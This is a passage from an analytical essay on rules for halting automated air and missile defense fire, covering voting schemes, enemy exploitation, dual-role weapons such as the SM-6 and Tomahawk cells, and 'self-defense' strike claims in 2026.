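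They also complain that the government has bought sensors and weapons but not the rules that connect them. More than 2,400 companies have qualified to compete for work under a contract worth up to $151 billion, and 12 are to build prototype space-based interceptors by 2028. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no award for the decision rule, a model to rehearse it or a test to prove it. They write partly from the industry's point of view and want the government to pay for this work, so they have some reason to stress the gap. Even so, deciding who controls the level would be much cheaper before companies build the software around an assumption.

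The answer may also matter outside the United States. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's command system could spread to American forces overseas. Those forces let batteries decide on ballistic missiles, whereas homeland defense keeps the decision near the President. If both used the same system, someone would have to choose one arrangement or build software that keeps the two separate.

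### Rank, codes and the reach of a halt

Requiring a higher rank to halt a defense can bring in someone with a wider view of the airspace and make a panicked halt less likely. But it adds a call, and the senior officer usually knows less about the battery's own faults than its crew. A 20-second call would fit within the 64 seconds available against the slow missile in the worked example, but not within the 11 available against the fast one. The call is also impossible if the radio fails, so a cut-off crew that discovers a software fault must be able to stop its own battery, whatever rule normally applies.

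Authentication checks that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. A computer can check a coded digital message almost instantly, while a spoken challenge and reply may take several seconds. Authentication protects against impostors, but not against an authorized officer who is wrong. It can also block a justified order to halt if a code has expired or the person who sees the mistake has no code. The Super Hornet crews who saw missiles coming from the *Gettysburg*, for example, could not have looked up a code.

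One solution is for a crew that receives an unverified request to spare a track to pause that shot for ten seconds while they authenticate the caller. This would leave them 54 seconds against the slow missile but only one against the fast missile, so for the fast missile the pause would need to be much shorter or unavailable. The system should accept only one unverified pause per track, because otherwise a caller could repeat the request until the missile arrived.

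The most promising arrangement would let one crew member immediately halt fire at a single track but require a second person to halt the whole system. But ten single-track halts in a row can have the same effect as stopping the battery. A commander could limit how many halts one person may order, perhaps to three a minute, and require a second person for any more. That limit would have to rise when many friendly aircraft were nearby, or it would block the most important halts.

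A system could also let anyone halt the whole battery without delay, but sound an alarm that immediately alerts the commander, the neighboring batteries and headquarters. On the *Hanit*, such an alarm would have alerted the captain that an officer had switched off the missile defense, without delaying the halt if it had been necessary. The halt could also expire after a few minutes unless someone renewed it or a fault made it unsafe to fire again.

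### Voting on a halt

The effect of requiring more than one person to vote for a halt is easy to calculate if the voters err independently. Suppose each voter wrongly votes for a halt for 1 percent of real attackers and fails to vote for one for 10 percent of friendly aircraft.

Suppose each of two people, acting independently, wrongly halts 1 percent of shots at real attackers and misses 10 percent of needed halts. If either can halt a shot alone, the pair wrongly halts about 2 percent of shots at real attackers (1 − 0.99²) and misses a needed halt only when both people miss it, which happens 1 percent of the time (0.1²). If both must agree to halt, wrong halts fall to 0.01 percent (0.01²), but the pair misses a needed halt whenever either person does, which happens 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²).

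Requiring two votes out of three is a compromise. A wrong halt then needs at least two people to make the same mistake, which has a chance of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single voter. The chance of missing a needed halt is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single voter.

The best rule depends on the lives at stake. The next table applies Patriot's record in Iraq to 100 engagements, so 82 targets are attackers and 18 are friendly. Its figures are based on two assumptions: every shot hits, and every attacker the crew does not fire on kills everyone it threatens.

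| Who can halt the shot | Expected deaths: missile threatening 20, or jet carrying 2 | Expected deaths: drone threatening 10, or airliner carrying 176 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 325 |
| Either of two | 33 | 48 |
| Both of two | 7 | 602 |
| Two of three | 1.5 | 89 |

A two-out-of-three vote is clearly best for the missile and the jet. For the drone and the airliner, letting either of two people stop the shot is better, because missing a needed halt does so much more harm. Requiring both to agree is by far the worst choice there.

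Real voters are also slow, and they share sources of error. Suppose each has only an 80 percent chance of voting before the system fires, and automatic mode ignores late votes. Someone who would vote for a needed halt 90 percent of the time then does so in time only 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Even if everyone votes in time, half of each person's errors might come from something that misleads all of them, such as a wrong label on a shared screen.

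| Who can halt the shot | Needed halts missed, independent voters | Needed halts missed, some votes late | Needed halts missed, shared errors | Wrong halts, independent voters | Wrong halts, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 28% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Both of two | 19% | 48% | 15% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 19% | 6% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

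When some votes arrive late, requiring two people to vote for a halt misses almost half of the needed halts. Shared errors do more damage to the requirement's main advantage, which is preventing wrong halts. A false report that fools one voter often fools the other, so wrong halts are 50 times as common as they would be if the voters' errors were independent.

The three people in a Patriot control station could use the two-of-three rule, but they look at much the same tracks. It would be better to give one vote to someone with different information, such as an air traffic controller who knows which flights are due. That person would need a working radio and would probably answer more slowly, and there may be no time to wait for their vote on a single target. Voting is better suited to halting the whole system over a suspected fault, since that decision can more often wait a few seconds, provided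 the crew can still act alone when cut off.

### What an enemy could do with the rules

If a defense is easy to halt, an enemy can try to look like something the defense should spare. In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that operators may give a whole formation the identity of one aircraft in it, which saves time but can protect an enemy that has joined the group. Enemy aircraft may also follow friendly ones home. The Joint Chiefs therefore suggest having fighters inspect returning aircraft before they reach the base, which catches some intruders without requiring a battery to fire into a mixed group.

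An enemy could also send a false order to stop. The damage would depend on how far the order reached, which is a good reason to require more proof for a system-wide halt than for a single-target one. If the enemy instead jammed genuine messages, the effect would depend on how the battery was controlled. Under centralized control, a battery that can't get permission holds its fire until its commander recognizes that contact is lost, while a battery under decentralized control keeps firing, but headquarters can't stop it from shooting at a friendly aircraft. An enemy who knew which mode was in use could time the jamming to exploit it, so commanders have reason to keep the mode secret and to rehearse losing contact.

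Making a defense harder to halt gives the enemy a different way to exploit it, by provoking wasteful fire. In the Red Sea, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times more than their targets. American doctrine recommends decoys and other deception to make an opponent waste weapons on false targets.

Suppose a battery has 32 interceptors and faces 40 objects arriving in random order, of which 30 are decoys and 10 are real missiles. If the crew can't halt any shots and the battery fires once at each object, it will run out with eight objects left, of which an average of two are real missiles. If the crew can halt fire at half the decoys, but also wrongly halts fire at 1 percent of the real missiles, the battery needs only about 25 interceptors and leaves an average of 0.1 missiles unopposed. In this case, making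 it easy to halt fire at a single target protects the city better than making it hard. The enemy's best response would be to make real missiles look like decoys, which would raise the crew's error rate.

An enemy might be able to trick Golden Dome's adjustable automation into firing too readily or too slowly. If the enemy learned what raised the level of automation, it might stage a false alarm to trigger automatic fire and use up interceptors. If it wanted to keep the slower human approval in place, it might hold the first part of an attack below the trigger. Secret triggers would help, but the officers who control the level need to know them, and an enemy can learn something from every alert. Commanders could vary the triggers and limit how many interceptors the system may fire before an official renews its permission. In a real attack, the system would stop firing if nobody renewed that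 permission in time, so commanders would have to set the limit high enough to cover the first wave.

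## Systems that both defend and attack

On one deployment in 2026, the American destroyer *Spruance* shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship missiles and fired dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). *Spruance* is a dual-role system, one that can both defend and attack. A commander who wanted it to stop attacking Iran but keep protecting itself could not have halted the whole ship, because that would have stopped its defenses too. A force can have separate halt rules for the two roles only if someone can say which rule covers each shot.

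### How the roles mix

The SM-6 is a ship-launched missile that the U.S. Navy first used against aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. It can also intercept ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and in 2016 it hit a surface target for the first time. *One missile, many missions* (2016), by the manufacturer RTX, explains that the same hardware does all three jobs. Since 2017, one version of the software has also covered all three, according to the U.S. Navy's *SM-6 Test Displays Range and Versatility* (2017). A commander therefore cannot lock away the anti-ship SM-6s and keep the defensive ones ready, because they are the same missiles. The problem will grow, because the Navy has agreed to buy up to $25 billion worth of them, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Orders $25 Billion Worth of Missile Interceptors*.

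Russia has reportedly made wider use of air defense missiles for attack. Since 2022, Ukrainian officials have accused it of firing S-300 missiles at ground targets in Kharkiv, Mykolaiv and other cities. The missile's warhead is designed to destroy aircraft, and the missile is inaccurate against buildings, but it can still kill the people inside them.

A launcher can serve both roles even when each missile it carries serves only one. Many warships carry the Mk 41, a block of vertical cells that can each hold an interceptor or a Tomahawk. *Japan Has Officially Joined The Tomahawk Cruise Missile Club* (Newdick, 2026) reports that a Japanese destroyer fired the country's first Tomahawk in July 2026. On land, the U.S. Army's Typhon launcher uses similar cells and can fire both the SM-6 and the Tomahawk.

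Russia complained for years that the Mk 41 launch cells at Aegis Ashore, the American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland, could hold Tomahawk cruise missiles. A 1987 treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including ground-launched Tomahawks. American officials replied that the sites lacked the software and equipment to fire them. In August 2019, about two weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on land. Pentagon officials said the test launcher differed from the ones in Europe. The sites may have been unable to fire a Tomahawk as equipped, but Russia could not see from outside whether anyone had changed the equipment.

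In a command network, the same data can serve both defense and attack. The U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links radars and launchers that used to work separately. When a sensor detects an enemy launch, the network calculates where the missile is going and where it came from. Interceptor crews need to know where it is going, and artillery crews can use the launch point to hit the launcher. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, writes that this information goes to offensive and defensive systems "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision". Williams is a technical director in the office that manages the network, and describes the link to offensive weapons as a prototype from test events, so this account is weak evidence of what crews can do in combat. The Army also plans to bring artillery and air defense units together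 with common sensors, launchers and fire control, according to Trimble's *Common Sensors, Launchers Coming To U.S Army Fires Units*.

A single mission can also include both defense and attack. In their 2017 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call offensive operations the "preferred method" of countering aircraft and missiles, because every missile destroyed on the ground is one fewer for the defense to face. Their list of suitable targets includes launchers, airfields, command posts and warships that carry missiles. They recommend putting a single commander in charge of both offensive and defensive operations, and note that the offensive operations may be preemptive. *The Iron Dome for America*, the White House order that began Golden Dome, similarly requires plans for defeating missile attacks "prior to launch" as well as in flight. An officer told to keep defending the country could read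 the instruction as permission to bomb a missile base.

### Interceptors that could hit satellites

An interceptor in orbit could probably attack some satellites too. A missile under power is a difficult target because it keeps accelerating, whereas a satellite follows a path that trackers can predict days ahead. In 2008 an American cruiser destroyed a failed American satellite with a modified SM-3, an interceptor designed for ballistic missiles. Not every interceptor could hit a satellite. A sensor that follows a hot exhaust plume might not find a cold satellite, and many communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 km, far above where boost-phase interceptors would work.

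China's reported test in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two roles apart. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, writes that Reuters first described a weapon that could attack another satellite. Three days later, Reuters reported that a satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired it at a missile launched from Earth, and that nobody knew whether it had worked. A private company had photographed Shiyan-33 from about 30 miles away before and after the test, but the pictures show no clear sign of a launcher. According to Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, the tracking company LeoLabs found possible anomalies in the satellite's behavior but not enough evidence to link them to a weapons test.

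Some American officials reportedly see the Chinese weapon as a threat to their satellites. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged that the United States also has weapons in orbit, which Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him describing as "capable of defending the joint force". Each government can call its own weapon defensive and the other's a threat, and both descriptions may be accurate.

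A software limit could keep the roles apart, for example by letting an interceptor fire only at an object that sensors first saw rising from the Earth within the past five minutes. A satellite takes at least about 90 minutes to orbit the Earth, so this would protect nearly everything already in space. It would not protect a rocket carrying a new satellite, which can look like a missile while its motor burns. American designers still have time to add such a limit. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027, according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

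### Halting by platform, weapon or purpose

The simplest way to halt offense and defense separately is by platform, so that bombers and rocket artillery stop while Patriot batteries keep working. The software needs little more than a list of units and a way to reach them. This works well for a unit with one job, such as an Iron Dome battery, but poorly for a destroyer or a fighter, which can both attack and defend. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) notes that aircraft and missions can shift from defense to offense and back as conditions change. It lists protecting other aircraft over enemy territory as an offensive mission, but protecting a radar plane can be a defensive one, and the same fighters can do both. If the U.S. Army combines its artillery and air defense units, fewer units will have only one job.

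A halt by weapon blocks some types of missile and leaves others available. The launch system needs a record of what is in each cell and a separate permission for each type. Such a rule is hard to misread because a computer can enforce it without assessing the battle. The SM-6 is a difficulty because it can hit surface targets as well as aircraft and missiles, though engineers could add a lock that blocks only its use against surface targets. A missile designed only for air defense can also be used to attack. In April 1988, American warships in the Persian Gulf fired Standard missiles, older relatives of the SM-6, at the Iranian missile boat *Joshan*.

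The last option is to halt by target and purpose, letting crews fire only at whatever is attacking them or about to attack. This comes closest to what people mean by defense, but it requires the most from the software, which has to identify the target and determine where it is heading, whether it has fired and whom it threatens. Even then, a person has to judge purpose, because no sensor can measure it. The rule also depends on correct identification, so it would not have protected the British Tornado that a Patriot system labeled a radar-hunting missile.

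### A destroyer told to stop attacking

Suppose a destroyer carrying SM-2, SM-6 and Tomahawk missiles is patrolling 60 km off a hostile coast. The SM-2 is mainly for air defense, and the Tomahawk is for attack. The captain receives an order to stop all attacks but keep defending the ship.

The answer depends on how headquarters has defined the halt. A platform rule might class the destroyer as defensive and leave all its weapons available. A weapon rule might block only the Tomahawks. A purpose rule might allow fire only at weapons heading for the ship and at anything about to launch one.

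| Target | Platform rule | Weapon rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| Aircraft that launched it, now leaving | Fire | Fire | Hold fire, unless it is likely to attack again |
| Ship preparing to fire | Fire | Fire, but not with Tomahawk | Fire only if an attack is imminent |
| Launcher 200 km away on land | Fire | No Tomahawk, but possibly SM-6 | Hold fire, unless a shot could prevent an imminent launch |

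All three rules let the crew shoot at the incoming missile. But if headquarters had classed the destroyer as offensive because of its Tomahawks, the platform rule would have halted its defenses too. The crew would then have had to rely on the self-defense exception.

The aircraft is a harder case. Suppose it released its missile from 70 km away, the nominal range of an Exocet, and turned for home. At 300 meters per second, the missile would arrive in just under four minutes, and if it steers itself, shooting down the aircraft would not stop it. The only defensive reason left to fire at the aircraft is that it may have another missile. The Iraqi fighter that attacked the *Stark* in 1987 fired two. Under the purpose rule, the crew could reasonably fire if the aircraft stayed within range or turned back, but they should let it go if it kept flying away.

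If a missile boat 40 km away aims its radar at the destroyer, the platform and weapon rules let the captain sink it, which might end a ceasefire. Under the purpose rule, the captain must judge whether the boat is about to fire, and a working defense should make the captain more willing to wait. Suppose the boat has 40 people aboard and a hit on the destroyer would kill 30. A captain who had no defense and wanted to minimize expected deaths would fire first only if the chance of an attack was above 57 percent. If the destroyer can stop 90 percent of the boat's missiles, that threshold rises to 93 percent. Both figures assume that firing first always prevents the attack, and they count the deaths of the boat's crew only if the boat was not going to attack. The destroyer's defenses might work much less well against a very fast missile, which would make waiting more dangerous.

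When the launcher is on land, the weapon rule blocks the Tomahawk, which is usually too slow for urgent self-defense, but lets the captain attack a target on land with an SM-6 because it counts as defensive. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 245 meters per second, so it would need nearly 14 minutes to cover 200 km. By then, a launcher that was ready to fire at noon would have fired and perhaps driven away, and the strike could prevent only a later launch. An SM-6 averaging 1,000 meters per second would arrive in about three minutes and 20 seconds. According to CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)*, the Navy has upgraded the missile for strikes.

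Combining the rules would be better. The order could lock the Tomahawks, leave SM-2 and SM-6 available against missiles and aircraft near the ship, and require the captain's recorded approval for a shot at another ship. It could bar shots at land targets unless headquarters approved them. The Navy would need a separate lock on the SM-6's surface mode, because the key-operated inhibit switch on an Aegis ship blocks all missile launches.

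### Calling an attack defense

Any exception for defense gives commanders a reason to describe their attacks as defensive. During a ceasefire with Iran in May 2026, American forces struck missile launch sites and boats that they said were trying to lay mines. The United States called these "self-defense" strikes (Ceder, 2026, *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire*). The description is fairly convincing for the boats, because a mine can sink a ship long after the boat that laid it has left.

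The claim of self-defense is less convincing for some of the strikes on 10 June. *US Navy's destroyer fires Tomahawk missile during strikes on Iran* (Bahtić, 2026) reports that the destroyer *Michael Murphy* fired Tomahawks in what CENTCOM again called self-defense. The targets included surveillance equipment, communications and air defense sites. The strikes began hours after President Trump vowed to hit Iran "hard", according to CBS News' *U.S. launches more strikes on Iranian targets after Trump promises to hit* (2026). CENTCOM said the targets threatened American forces and commercial shipping. That may be true, since a coastal radar can find ships for a missile battery. But nearly all of an enemy's military equipment threatens somebody. If that is enough to make a strike defensive, a halt on attacks would prevent almost no strikes.

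Separate launch permissions would help against relabeling by a captain. If only headquarters could unlock the Tomahawks, the captain would have to ask and give a reason, and there would be a record of both. Separate permissions would not help when the order comes from the President, as it did on 10 June.

Geographic limits are less open to dispute because a computer can check coordinates but not motives. The destroyer's software might reject any aim point on land, or any target more than 100 km from the ship. But an enemy who knew about these limits could keep firing from the shore while the destroyer used up its interceptors, so headquarters would have to be able to lift them if the attacks continued.

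Doubtful cases could also count as offensive by default, so that whoever wants to fire has to show that the shot is defensive. One practical test is whether the target would hurt someone before the crew could ask headquarters for permission. An incoming missile clearly meets this test, and a missile boat might. A radar station that will still be there tomorrow does not, even if the commander calls the strike defensive. The default is riskier when interceptors are scarce, because each launcher left intact may fire missiles that take several more interceptors to stop.

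### One fault in both roles

Some faults require halting both attack and defense, at least for a while. Suppose an error in a shared network places every track 5 km from its true position. Artillery firing at a reported launch site could hit a village instead, and interceptors might miss or chase friendly aircraft. Stopping only the attacks would leave a dangerous defense running on the same wrong data.

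Artillery and air defenses can still be halted in different ways. Stopping the artillery at once usually does little harm. Instead of stopping, air defense crews could disconnect from the network, go back to their own radars and approve each shot by hand. A ship whose main system is suspect could still use Phalanx, which has its own radar. If the tracks from the crews' own radars also looked wrong, they would have to stop completely, but perhaps only briefly. Restarting the Patriot system took no more than 90 seconds in 1991.

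Batteries that share a network still need something to fall back on. The U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) lets a launcher use data from almost any sensor on the network, so a battery can keep fighting after an attack destroys its radar. But a launcher with no radar of its own nearby has to stop if the network fails. The Army's move toward common sensors and fire control could save money and give commanders more choices, but it could also let one software error affect many more weapons. That risk is a strong reason to keep some independent equipment, even if it is older and less capable.

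The locks need the same independence. If one computer decides both what the destroyer may shoot at and which missiles it may launch, an error could block its interceptors or release its Tomahawks. A physical key for each type of missile would be safer, though the crew would need time to turn it. Software could still separate the SM-6's two uses, but the ship should have another way to disable that missile if the software fails.

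### What an opponent can see

Iranian officers watching the destroyer could not tell whether its Tomahawks were locked, or whether they would still be locked an hour later. The hatches over the missile cells look the same either way, and the ship's radar stays on for defense. An SM-6 launched from the deck might be heading for an aircraft or a ship.

Arms control negotiators have dealt with similar problems by looking for physical differences. The SALT II agreement of 1979 used visible features to distinguish aircraft that could perform a particular mission from similar ones that could not. A defense site could have launch cells too short for a Tomahawk, but they might also be too short for the largest interceptors. Inspection is another possibility. In early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States offered Russia a way to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the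 Aegis Ashore sites, in return for similar access to Russian bases, according to leaked American documents.

Inspecting ships would be harder but still possible. Warships normally reload their Mk 41 cells in port, so if inspectors confirmed that a destroyer had no Tomahawks before it sailed, it would probably have none for the whole voyage. Inspectors could do little about the SM-6s, which the ship needs for defense, and no navy would want an opponent to know exactly how many interceptors it had.

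A promise about where weapons will land is easier to check than one about which systems will be switched on or off. An opponent has to guess what a government's promise to "only defend itself" covers, but a single explosion on the opponent's territory would break a promise that no weapons will strike there. But the opponent would discover the breach only after the damage, and would still have to work out who fired and whether wreckage from an interceptor had caused it.

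An opponent may not find it reassuring when a force halts its attacks but keeps its defenses running. A commander who sincerely wanted to end the fighting would keep them on during a ceasefire, but so would one who was pausing to reload before another attack. Defenses are more useful to an attacker who has already destroyed most of the other side's missiles. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its enemy has 30 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile. If the country fires all 100, about 76 get through. If the enemy first destroys 80 on the ground and the country fires the other 20, about four get through.

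A country in that position might fire early, before it could lose its missiles, even if the other side had truly stopped attacking. Trevithick notes that people have long worried that space-based interceptors could create this kind of instability. Moving strike aircraft and missile ships out of range would be more reassuring than an announcement, because the opponent could see them leave and would have some warning if they came back. But it would also remove ships the defense may need, because destroyers like *Spruance* both attack and defend.

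Past behavior also affects how an opponent interprets the halt. *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (Sampson, 2026) reports that American forces struck such sites again on 26 June. The next day, PressTV's *US CENTCOM reports renewing aggression against Iran* (2026) described new American strikes as aggression and Iran's recent attack on American forces as a response. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster and had a strong motive to describe events that way. But after several rounds of Tomahawk and bomb strikes that the United States called self-defense, Iranian commanders would have had little reason to believe an American promise to use force only for defense.
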